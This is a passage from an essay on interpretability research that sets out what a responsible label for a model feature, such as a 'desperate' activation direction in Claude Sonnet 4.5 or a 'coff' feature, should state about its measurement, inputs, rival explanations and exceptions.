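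Joshi and colleagues warn against projecting human concepts onto structures that may have no human counterpart, and suggest that some findings will need new words. They cite work in which chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts taken from a chess-playing network. People can evidently learn an unfamiliar concept from examples, so researchers don't have to label every feature with the nearest familiar word.

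### What a responsible label states

A short name is harmless if readers can easily find what stands behind it. For the "desperate" direction, a responsible label would state:

- **The measurement:** how closely the activations at one layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 match the direction calculated from the "desperate" stories.
- **The input distribution:** 1,200 short stories that the model itself wrote, followed by checks on ordinary documents and conversations.
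- **The alternatives tested:** general properties of neutral dialogue, which the researchers largely removed. "Urgency" is an obvious rival and needs a test of its own.
- **The known exceptions:** the direction also responds to the desperation of users and fictional characters, and it doesn't track a lasting state.

If researchers have changed the activations and observed the effects, the label should report those effects separately, with the strength of the change and the prompts they used. The "coff" feature needs this kind of label too, and its short name should be "the letters 'coff'".
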